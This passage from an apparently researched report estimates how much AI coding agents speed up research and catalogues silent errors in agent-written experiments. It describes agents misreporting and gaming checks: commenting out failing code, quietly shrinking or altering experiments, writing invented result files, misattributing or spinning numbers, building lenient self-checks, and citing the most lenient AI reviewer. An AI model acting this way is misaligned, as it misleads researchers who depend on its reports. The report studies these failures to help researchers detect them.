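An eightfold increase in code also seems to rule out strict complements, where code and other work must stay in fixed proportion. In that case, even if coding became instant, researchers could only expand their other work to fill the whole day. They could then use at most 1/(1 − β) times as much code, where β is the share of their time spent coding before AI. The limit is twice as much code if β is 0.5, and an eightfold increase would need a β of at least 0.875. Kwa goes further and argues that σ is probably at least 0.5. At a σ of 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of researchers'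 time, which he finds implausible.

This argument assumes that researchers had a use for all the extra code. If much of it is unnecessary, code output can grow eightfold even when other work strictly limits how fast research proceeds.

Kwa also tries a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code. In a safety experiment, the grader might be high-stakes, while a page for browsing replies would be low-stakes. If researchers had divided their coding time equally between the two, AI would have to speed up low-stakes coding by a factor of 22.6 and high-stakes coding by a factor of 2.8, and the uplift would be 2.49. Over the range of splits he finds plausible, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

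### Objections to the estimate

AI may simply write longer code. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, adding 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines with it. Kwa uses a central value of 1.83, which he calls "sketchy". Dividing by this value reduces the estimate from 8 to 4.4 times as much code. With that adjustment, the version with high- and low-stakes code gives an uplift of about 1.84 to 2.08.

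He replies that wordiness can't explain the recent growth. Anthropic's code output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times within two quarters, and he doesn't think newer models are much wordier. This suggests that wordiness inflates the count by no more than about a factor of two, but even that would bring the uplift down to around 2. He also concedes that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

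Much of the extra code may also be barely useful, like the Cadillac tasks in METR's transcripts. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw a project's task dependencies and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that the time saved on such tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. One of the two started building personal apps only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him.

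Kwa replies that his formulas already make each extra piece of code worth less than the last. He also suggests a lower limit on the value of this kind of code, which people mostly produce with less than a 25-fold speedup. If they choose to spend an hour on it instead of writing core code by hand, what they produce must be worth at least as much as the core code they would have written in that hour. It therefore has at least 1/25 of the value of core code that would take equally long to write by hand.

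But researchers may not choose their tasks that carefully. Kwa accepts that they may code more because it has become fun or convenient, or because company policy encourages it. This is the most serious objection to his method, which infers the value of code from the time people spend on it. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt people's judgment here, since the developers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

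Kwa presents the estimate as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but nobody besides Kwa did. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds a twofold uplift for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates that only around 2.5 times as much useful code remains. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

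The estimate could also be too low. If AI makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas figure rises from 2.83 to 3.22. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Evidence from general software suggests a weaker link between code and finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Under Kwa's formula, 180% more code would mean 67% more output if β were 0.5, and 30% more if β were about 0.25. The comparison is loose, because 180% is the top of a range and releases vary in size. Research also has no exact equivalent of a release, but it has the same gap between code that runs and a result someone can use.

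### Why a whole laboratory speeds up less

A large AI laboratory needs computing power as well as researchers, so doubling everyone's speed doesn't double its progress. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research and development is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held constant, a researcher uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace by 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

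This makes Kwa's estimate compatible with Anthropic's much more cautious official position. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that Anthropic's internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development that the company can attribute to AI. Anthropic also considers the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that the company kept to this position in November with Claude Mythos 5.2, and thinks it was wrong to do so. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in capability. The best guess of 1.9 is only just below the threshold, and outsiders can't check it properly because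 of Anthropic's redactions. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

Some reports use a year-on-year comparison instead. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes METR's finding as development around twice as fast as a year earlier, but AI may not account for all of that increase. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula would multiply the pace by about 1.6 without any help from AI.

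### What limits a small safety group

None of these sources estimates the labour and compute exponents for a small safety group, and those exponents could be very different from a large laboratory's. A group that mostly prompts existing models needs little computing power of its own. It pays for model calls instead, and a single experiment can be cheap.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. If both models are priced at this rate, the comparison of two models on 300 harmful requests takes 600 calls and costs about $13, assuming 200 tokens per prompt and 500 per reply. A grader at the same price that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 50 for each reply adds $6. One run therefore costs about $19, and a sweep over 20 prompt wordings with five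 repeats of each costs about $1,900. When sweeps took days to code, the coding time limited this spending. With an agent writing the code, the group's budget may become the limit instead.

Training models or leaving agents to work for days costs more. In one Anthropic project, agents worked on an open safety problem for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour. A large company may easily afford that, but it could take up much of a small group's annual compute budget.

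Checking takes researchers' time, which more API credit can't replace. A researcher who reads 60 of the 600 replies in each run, at a minute each, spends an hour per run. If an agent finishes ten variants in a day, that leaves ten hours of reading, so the researcher either falls behind or reads less of each run. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its own work if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

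A group with the resources to run and check its experiments may still be limited by a lack of good ideas. Anthropic tested how well its models choose the next step in an investigation, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Five months earlier, the figure for the best model was 51%. But the test included only moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so it doesn't show that a model would choose better over a whole project. It also used only investigations that people had already decided to pursue.

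What limits a group's research speed can also change from month to month. If a group has finished runs that nobody has read, a faster coding agent will only produce more unread results. If its agents are idle because nobody has a good experiment to give them, more API credit won't help. Faster coding helps most when the group has a clear question, money for the runs and someone with time to read the results.

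## Errors in generated experiment code that raise no alarm

A silent error is a mistake that lets the code run to the end but produces a believable, wrong result. These errors are part of the reason researchers spend so much of their time reading results. Tests catch few of them in experiments, because researchers don't know the correct result in advance and so can't test for it.

*AlphaLab* (2026), which describes a system of agents that run machine-learning experiments by themselves, reports that crashes were the most common failure in generated code. The crashes typically came from running out of GPU memory or calling a function that a newer library version had removed, and the agents generally fixed them without help. Bugs in the evaluation code were rarer but more dangerous, because they silently corrupted every result that depended on that code. An agent that is good at fixing crashes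 therefore mostly removes errors a person would have noticed anyway. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, likewise reports that the main difficulty is getting research code that is correct, since plausible code is now easy to get.

In safety research, a bug can also be mistaken for a finding about the model. zihaoliu's essay *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* gives an example from research on reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If a bug always sets the reward to zero, the model learns nothing and behaves at random, and the researcher may conclude that it has stopped cheating.

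### How a parsing bug creates a difference between two models

Suppose the two-model comparison uses 1,000 prompts, and both models truly comply with 30% of them. A language model grades each response and should end its output with a verdict in a fixed format. A few lines of code extract the verdict and save a 1 for compliance or a 0 for refusal. Occasionally the verdict is missing or malformed, and the first version of the code crashes. The agent fixes the crash by catching the error and returning 0, so every unparseable output now counts as a refusal.

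Suppose also that model B writes longer replies, and that the grader often reaches its length limit on them before giving a verdict. The grader's output is then unparseable for 2% of model A's replies and 20% of model B's. If this happens equally often for compliant replies and refusals, the measured rates are:

Model A: 0.30 × 0.98 = 29.4%

Model B: 0.30 × 0.80 = 24.0%

If we treat the two sets of replies as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.294 × 0.706/1000 + 0.240 × 0.760/1000), or about 2.0 percentage points. The 5.4-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least this large less than 1% of the time. The researcher wrongly concludes that model B is safer, when its replies are only longer.

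More data and better statistics make this worse. With 300 prompts, z would have been about 1.5, and the researcher might not have pursued the result. A prompt-by-prompt comparison, which is more suitable here, would give a z of nearly 7 if both models complied with the same 300 requests.

Leaving out the unparseable outputs gives the right answer here, since 294/980 and 240/800 are both 30%. But this works only because parsing failed equally often for compliant and non-compliant replies. If 150 of model B's 200 failures had been compliant replies, leaving them out would give 150/800, or 18.8%. An agent fixing a crash makes a research decision in passing when it chooses how to handle missing verdicts.

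### Failures that turn into ordinary numbers

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports the same trouble with zeros in a real project. It describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the research, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments using Anthropic's mid-2025 models. One project needed a working copy of Dreamer, a system that learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. The agent's copy passed dummy rewards of zero to the part that learns to predict reward, so that part had nothing to learn. The other parts kept learning, so training didn't stop.

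The copy performed 95% below published results, which made any comparison with it meaningless. The same code also contained a command that stopped the training signal from flowing back through a network, even though the project was supposed to test that signal's effect. A separate evaluation agent eventually rated the experiment's fidelity as "Low", so in this case the results were bad enough for the problem to be noticed.

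Agents sometimes get rid of an error message by disabling the code that caused it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures in coding agents, lists a case in which an agent dealt with a type error by silently commenting out code.

The bad value can also come from outside the experiment's code. Most safety experiments access models and datasets through an API, a service that one program uses to request things from another. A broken API usually returns an error, but sometimes it returns a normal-looking response with the wrong content. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies such failures in 15 real APIs. Even after a warning marked a result as suspect, agents gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. Many mentioned the warning and reported lower confidence but still gave a number. When a short prompt allowed the answer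 "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%. The grader in the parsing example has a similar flaw because its code can save only a 1 or a 0, with no value for a missing verdict.

### Misread instructions

Code can also be free of bugs but do the wrong task. A researcher might ask for the rate of harmful compliance and get a grader that looks for refusal phrases such as "I can't help" and counts everything else as compliance. A reply that changes the subject then scores the same as one with working instructions for a weapon.

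*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how consistently agents make mistakes like this on ordinary software. Four models each tried 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times, 1,000 runs in total. Mehta recorded whether the agent submitted a fix and whether the fix passed the project's tests.

| Model | Runs with a submitted fix | Runs with a working fix | Tasks with five submissions and no working fix |
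|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 submitted something every time, so someone who checked only whether jobs finished would have seen no failures. Gemini submitted least often but produced more working fixes than GPT-5, and many of its failures were visible because it ran out of steps without submitting.

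For most tasks, a model's five runs either all worked or all failed. In one task, Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, was silently converting certain arrays to another type. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, a change of four lines. In all five runs, Claude treated the task as a request to keep the conversion and add a warning, which took it 30 to 50 steps per run. GPT-5 made the same mistake in 7 steps, and all ten submissions, five from each model, failed.

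Mehta also reports that the wrong fixes for a task closely resembled each other. But Mehta compared them with fixes for unrelated tasks, and any two attempts at the same bug will share file names and surrounding code. The all-or-nothing pattern is better evidence that the models repeated a misreading.

Faulty tests may explain some of these failures. Every model failed the same eight tasks in every run, which Mehta attributes to bug reports whose obvious reading suggests the wrong fix. Tests that rejected correct fixes would produce the same result, and Mehta concedes that the test suites can be incomplete.

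Two simple prompts made almost no difference to success rates. Asking the agent to state its understanding of the bug first moved Claude's rate from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. Asking GPT-5 to begin with a failing test resulted in a rate of 44.0%, although the number of tasks it got wrong in all five runs fell from 19 to 16. In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model still edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. A researcher who asks an agent to fix a grader that already works runs the same risk of unnecessary edits.

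Three of the four models date from 2025, and Mehta ran them in a very basic agent program. Current agents should solve more of these tasks, but a higher success rate wouldn't by itself make the remaining failures easier to notice.

### Drift back to common defaults

Agents often do the usual thing when an instruction asks for something unusual. This happened in Trehan and Chopra's one completed project, where agents tested whether semantic entropy could detect jailbreaks. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary in meaning. The datasets included HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Some HarmBench prompts keep part of the request in a separate context field, but the agent assumed the standard format of a prompt and an output and at first ignored that field.

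The data would still load without an error. But if a prompt asks the model to expand on a text and the text is missing, the model may refuse only because it has nothing to expand on. The measured refusal rate would then include refusals caused by missing text.

The project also produced degenerate outputs, which the agents didn't flag until a person stepped in. It still led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, and the paper passed the organizers' code audit. People dealt with the known problems before publication, so the published paper didn't need correcting, but the errors had reached the evaluation stage of a real safety project.

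In another of the four projects, agents kept returning to an outdated library for the card game Hanabi, even though their instructions named an alternative. When an unrelated error came up, they attributed it to the new library and switched back. Trehan and Chopra observed these problems across four projects with 2025 models and didn't count how often each occurred.

Agents in other fields show the same drift. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 physics papers and asked them to reproduce the computed results from scratch. One older paper wrote its equations in terms of quark mass, but the agent used κ, the standard parameter in modern software. It then misread the paper's k, which stood for another physical quantity, as κ, so its code mixed two incompatible sets of equations. Papers also leave out details such as starting values and stopping rules. According to Qiu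 and colleagues, agents tend to fill these in with the most common choice without considering whether it suits the paper.

A safety experiment has many settings that the agent has to choose if the plan doesn't give them, such as the sampling temperature (which controls how random a model's replies are), the system prompt and the maximum reply length. Any of these three can change how often a model refuses.

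### Quiet changes to the experiment

When an experiment is too slow or too big for the machine, an agent can shrink it so that it finishes. In the two-model comparison, an agent that hits a limit on model calls might run only the first 200 prompts. If the file lists the prompts by topic, those 200 could all be about malware.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, audited 30 attempts by an agent system to reproduce well-known machine-learning papers. They gave the system a list of what each paper required, including the dataset, the essential parts of the method and the baselines to compare against, and then checked the code and results against that list. The system executed successfully 93% of the time, but only 13 of the 30 attempts were free of violations. The other 17 often had more than one:

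| Problem | Attempts, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Stopped before finishing all the required experiments | 16 |
| Changed the protocol without saying so | 6 |
| Left out or replaced a core part of the comparison | 5 |
| Reversed the paper's conclusion by running at too small a scale | 4 |
| Saved results under names the checker didn't expect | 2 |

An agent trying to reproduce PEGASUS, a model for summarizing text, couldn't download the pretrained weights, so it started from random weights and trained on 50,000 samples for three passes. PEGASUS then scored 32% below one older model and 55% below another, although it had scored best in the original paper. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the paper was wrong. But the agent had tested how quickly an untrained network learns, and the paper makes no claim about that.

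In another attempt, all nine runs on the required robot-control tasks crashed. The report claimed success on such tasks anyway, citing a much simpler balancing problem. (How agents misread and misreport results is the subject of the next section.)

The audit's counts are rough. Its example task specifies a laptop GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory, so some experiments probably could not have run in full, which would raise the number of incomplete attempts. The software sorts failures partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch". The audit also describes one case in two different ways. In one, the agent replaced a text generator with exact-match lookups, and in the other, the generator answered from memory when the document search failed. The attempts also came from the audit's own system, which Yu and colleagues designed to prevent these shortcuts, so the figures don't give a rate for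 ordinary coding agents.

One of Trehan and Chopra's projects was meant to combine a learned model of a game world with a method that plans by searching through possible actions. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and the cloud service cut off long runs. Claude Code treated the slowness as a bug and rewrote the training script to use a simpler, standard method without search. The new script ran but no longer tested the original idea. *Agon* (2026), which describes a large automated research system, reports the same pattern and adds that the change can be seen only by comparing the code with the plan.

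### Invented data

The most serious error of this kind is a results file that no experiment produced. Qiu and colleagues saw agents write a plausible simulation that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. Without finding the cause, the agents then wrote the output file using a simplified formula, fixed values or a hand-fitted curve. The file had the right columns and believable numbers, so it was hard to tell from the file alone that the simulation hadn't produced them.

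Qiu and colleagues describe a case in which an agent had to simulate a system of many interacting quantum particles. It wrote what looked like a complete program, but a central stage only repeated the warm-up. The plotting scripts didn't use the simulation. They drew smooth decay curves from constants the agent had typed in, and several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. The agent had been explicitly told not to type in results. Qiu and colleagues think agents gradually lose track of such instructions over a long session.

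Interpretability researchers at Goodfire have seen this too, and call it "shortcutting". In their example, an agent can't download a dataset, so it plots the trend it expected to find. The agent openly says what it is doing, but someone could copy the figure into a slide without the explanation in the transcript.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) includes tasks in which the agent had no permission to read the data it needed, so the only honest outcome was to report the problem. An agent using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote a made-up result file on two of six such tasks, and one using the larger Qwen3-32B did so on three of six. When the researchers turned on a software layer that changed how errors reached the agents, they reported the problem in all 12 runs and never produced a file. The sample is tiny and the models are weak, but the results suggest that fabrication depends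 partly on how clearly the agent learns that the data is unavailable.

### Leaks and mixed-up files

Leakage happens when test data gets into the training data, which makes a model look better than it is. The essay by zihaoliu warns about this in general terms but gives no case in which an agent caused it. Suppose a researcher wants a classifier that detects harmful requests, and the dataset contains several paraphrases of each request. An agent could split the rows at random, which is the usual default, and leave 40% of the test requests with a paraphrase in the training set. If the classifier gets 98% of those right and 70% of the others, its measured accuracy is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.70, or about 81%, while its accuracy on new requests would be 70%.

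Files from different versions of an experiment can also end up in one analysis. For example, if an agent fixes the grader halfway through a sweep and then averages every file in the folder, half of the scores in the average come from the old grader. *Agon* reports this problem in its own system, where logs and results were scattered over several servers with no central index and the combined numbers were "internally consistent and factually wrong".

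Testing each script separately doesn't catch errors in the connections between scripts. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a personal-assistant system of about 40 scheduled jobs. It had 4,286 unit tests, yet silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest-lasting ones were in the connections between components, which no test covered. Wu's system isn't research code, but an experiment that passes files from a sampling script to a grader and then to a plotting script has the same kind of connections, and usually far fewer tests.

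### What is different from human bugs

People make all of these mistakes too. Researchers wrote code that caught exceptions and returned zero long before they had agents. Mehta tested only AI systems, as did Yu and colleagues. Physicists reproduced every paper in PRBench, but a second expert checked their solutions, so they can't be used to measure how often a person's first attempt is wrong. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether agents make more silent errors per experiment than people do.

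An agent's wrong code tends to look competent. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, the best agent in PRBench, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. No agent scored above 90% in every category on any paper. In one task, an agent correctly described the equations for an electron escaping from an atom, but then reversed a condition in the code, which excluded the main ways for the electron to escape. A reviewer who read only the agent's explanation would have found nothing wrong. These models date from early 2026 or before, so the scores are probably out of date, but the gap between describing a method and implementing it matters for anyone who reviews an agent's work by reading summaries.

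Agents also run many more experiments. Suppose that 5% of experiments contain a silent error, whoever writes them. A researcher who finishes two a week by hand produces a wrong result about every ten weeks. With agents finishing ten a day, the researcher gets one about every two days.

Agents also repeat the same mistakes, which can greatly weaken replication by copies of one model. Suppose three people each have a 10% chance of getting an experiment wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, and even then they would probably get different answers. If the three were instead copies of one model that misread the task in the same way, they could all be wrong up to 10% of the time, with the same answer. Mehta's results are closer to this second case.

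Using a different model helps less than one might hope. Mehta's overlap figure for GPT-5 and Llama 4 implies that Llama 4 also failed silently on about 17 of the 19 tasks where GPT-5 did. Llama 4 failed silently on 33 of the 50 tasks, so chance alone would have produced an overlap of 12 or 13. Still, on 16 tasks, only one of the four models failed silently, and there a second model would at least not have failed in the same consistent way.

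## How agents misread and misreport results

Even when the code and the scores in the output files are correct, the agent can make mistakes when it summarizes the results in a sentence, table or plot. A busy researcher may read only that summary.

An agent can misreport the comparison in which model A complied with 20% of 300 harmful requests and model B with 15% through fabrication, misattribution or spin. Fabrication means reporting a number that no run produced, such as a rate for a third model the agent never tested. Misattribution means reporting a number from a run under the wrong model, metric or condition, such as giving B's 15% as A's rate. Spin means exaggerating what correct numbers show, or reporting only the flattering ones. An example of spin is calling B "far safer" and leaving out the interval for the difference, which starts at 1 point.

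### Numbers from the wrong run

The best evidence on the first two comes from 135 papers written by agents. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems from working scientists, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each problem, each agent received an earlier paper with its code and data, ran new experiments and wrote a follow-up. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, then compared each follow-up with the agent's code and logs.

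Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this integrity check. The paper didn't match its code in 90 cases, some numbers contradicted the records in 85, and 68 papers reported work that the agent hadn't done. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

A number that contradicts the records could be invented or just misplaced. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. The annotators saw each number in its sentence or table, next to the three closest matches from the agent's result files, and could open other files too. 45 of the numbers turned out to be settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

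| What the annotators found | Reported results |
|---|---|
| The files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| The files give this value, but for something else | 47 |
| The files don't contain the value | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed, or 81% after weighting for how the team drew its sample. Some of the other six came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them, so they aren't necessarily fabrications.

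The weighted figures suggest that about a quarter to a third of the reported results lacked proper support. The figure of 53 out of 211 isn't the overall error rate, because the sample deliberately included many easily traced numbers.

One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the baseline's score. Another reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and a third reported one seed's result as the average over three. One "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The judge's notes describe similar errors in the text, such as a paper that reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

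All of this evidence comes from one benchmark in the physical sciences, and both annotators were on the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled. Safety experiments could easily have the same problem, because a sweep over models, prompts and seeds produces hundreds of similar numbers with similar names.

### Tracing a number back to its source

The obvious test is to search the agent's files for the reported number. This accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, since a misattributed number is in the files by definition. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares the words around the number with the words around each match:

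score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of words near the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the matching entry's label and file path. The score is high when the two sets share many words and low when the entry has a long, generic description. For example, a paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the matching entry, 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38. A claimed result of 0.1000 had 24 matches, but the best one, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11.

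The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, made by slightly changing the number's last digits. It certifies the original if its score is at least 0.12 and every decoy scores lower. Without the decoys, a wrong number could pass by chance in a file full of similar values.

The checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were correct, so a pass is good evidence that a number is right. But it found only about a third of the traceable numbers, and most of those it didn't certify were correct, so a failure only means that someone should check the number.

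When a report compares models, the checker can also certify a number that belongs to the wrong one. Suppose a report gives "model A compliance rate" as 15.0%, and the file has that value under "results, model B, compliance rate". The two labels share three words out of six, so the score is 3/(√6 × √4), or 0.61, far above the cutoff. The checker will certify the number unless a decoy matches something similar.

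On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. These are lower bounds, and Astra's figure comes from just four papers. Claude Opus 5.5 was among the seven, although the judge had accepted most of its headline numbers. The judge considered only two or three traceability questions per paper, so it could easily miss problems further down the paper.

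The pass rate also depends on the judge. When the team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using a different agent program, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the same papers. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents last.

This study did not test any way to reduce misattribution. Longer runs had lower integrity scores because the slower agents were also less accurate. For a given agent, run length made no clear difference. Alfaqeeh and colleagues propose having a script insert numbers from the result files, so that agents don't retype them, and expect this to remove most of the errors. It would prevent copying mistakes, but a script that reads the baseline's entry instead of the proposed method's will print the wrong number every time. The agents in the benchmark also already inserted many computed values automatically.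 The main advantage may be that the script shows which entry it read.

Checking an agent's reported results requires its records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of 24 automated research systems released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces.

### Dressing up a weak result

In statistics, p-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Goodfire uses the term more broadly for agents that put a positive spin on negative results. In one of its examples, an agent describes an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". In another, the final report emphasizes the one input in 100 that gave a positive result.

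An F1 score combines a classifier's precision and recall. For a classifier that flags harmful requests, precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that flags every request has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of requests that are harmful. Its F1 score is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.5 when a third of the requests are harmful.

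| Share of requests that are harmful | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 33% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.89 |

On a balanced dataset, a trained classifier with an F1 of 0.5 scores worse than code that always answers "harmful". If only 1% of requests are harmful, an F1 of 0.5 is a good result. Goodfire doesn't give the base rate in its example.

A classifier can have a lower F1 than flagging every request would and still be useful. One that flags a third of the harmful requests and nothing else has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.5. To interpret the score, a reader needs the precision, the recall and the F1 from flagging everything.

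A method that appears to succeed on one input in 100 may have done so by chance. If the method does nothing, but each input has a 5% chance of looking like a success, at least one of 100 independent inputs will look like a success 99.4% of the time.

Selecting the best run from a sweep has the same effect. Suppose a researcher compares the two models under 20 prompt wordings, the models truly comply equally often under every wording, and each measured gap has an independent standard error of 3 percentage points. The largest gap in one chosen direction will average about 5.6 points. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that agents in InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test, did many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one and barely disclosed the selection. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

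Caveats can make a report less clear. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* covers an experiment in which agents worked on the questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, and the original authors reviewed the results. Both of the agents' papers were rejected. One reviewer found the writing so hedged that it often hid what the agent had done and found. The agents had also consulted several AI reviewers and cited the most lenient one in their final reports.

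### Mistaking a bug for a breakthrough

Goodfire calls another habit "eureka-ing". An agent makes an error, gets a result that is obviously too good, such as 100% accuracy, and accepts it.

A rough calculation shows why a perfect score should make a researcher suspicious. Suppose 5% of experiments contain a silent error, and one in ten of those errors produces a perfect score. A bug then causes a perfect score in 0.5% of experiments. A classifier whose true accuracy is 95% gets all of 200 test requests right only 0.0035% of the time (0.95^200). With these numbers, a perfect score is about 150 times more likely to come from a bug than from a correct experiment. This would not hold for an easy task, where true accuracy might be 99.9%, so the agent needs to estimate a plausible score before it sees the result.

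Agents were making this mistake in 2024. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that turns research ideas into finished papers. One experiment involved cross-validation, which estimates a model's performance by splitting the data into parts and testing on each part in turn. The system was supposed to try a variant meant to save energy, using two, three, four and five parts, but the code stopped at two. It also didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. The variant performed better in the results, which should be impossible because it can't improve performance.

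The AI Scientist completed 7 of 12 experiments and wrote a paper about each. Four of the seven papers contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers, though this count doesn't distinguish fabricated numbers from misattributed ones. One paper claimed that its algorithm was more energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, even though memory use had increased. None of the papers included confidence intervals.

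Beel and colleagues used GPT-4o and one small dataset of film ratings, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the much newer agents in *Into the Unknown* still misreported baselines in 15 of 135 papers.

### How plots mislead

These studies don't count misleading plots, apart from structural faults such as missing or repeated figures. A plot can mislead even when every value in it comes from the correct file.

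An agent's report may leave out rows. Suppose a sweep covers 20 prompt wordings. Model A complies 20% of the time on every wording, while model B complies 10% of the time on 16 of them and 35% on the other four, for an average of 15%. If model B's jobs for those four wordings fail and the plotting code skips missing values, the chart shows 10% for model B, and the gap between the models appears to be 10 points instead of 5.

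An agent's own completeness check may not catch missing runs. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. The agent then built its completeness check from the script's list, which lacked the other four runs, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Lee and colleagues found some form of overly lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 transcripts they read.

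Starting a chart's axis above zero exaggerates differences. If model A scores 20% and model B scores 15%, A's bar is a third taller than B's on an axis that starts at zero, but six times as tall on an axis that starts at 14%. Plotting software often fits the axis of a line or dot plot to the data by default, so an agent can exaggerate a difference this way without choosing to.

Error bars can be harder to check because they depend on what counts as one independent observation. Say each model answers the 300 prompts five times, giving 1,500 scores. An agent that treats all 1,500 as independent gets a 95% interval of 18% to 22% for A and about 13% to 17% for B, which don't overlap. But if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the repeats add no information, and there are only 300 independent observations. The intervals are then about 15% to 25% and 11% to 19%, which overlap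 a good deal. In practice, answers to the same prompt are usually similar but not identical, so the correct intervals are somewhere between these two cases.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If a researcher trains three copies of a model to show that a training method reduces harmful compliance, the result has to hold across training runs, so the sample size is three, however many prompts each copy answers. When two models answer the same prompts, the plot should ideally show the confidence interval for the paired difference.

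### Lapses or incentives

Carelessness and a trained tendency to report good news can lead to the same error in an agent's report. If training rewarded reports that looked successful, a model might keep writing them when the results were poor, whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues see these errors as mostly poor record-keeping. The judge's criteria for agreement between paper and code failed 52% of the time, while those for hard-coded values failed only 1% of the time. But misattributed numbers can also favour the agent's own method. Carelessness should hurt that method about as often as it helps, and the study doesn't report how many of the 47 misattributed numbers helped it. If 31 or more had, chance would have been an unlikely explanation.

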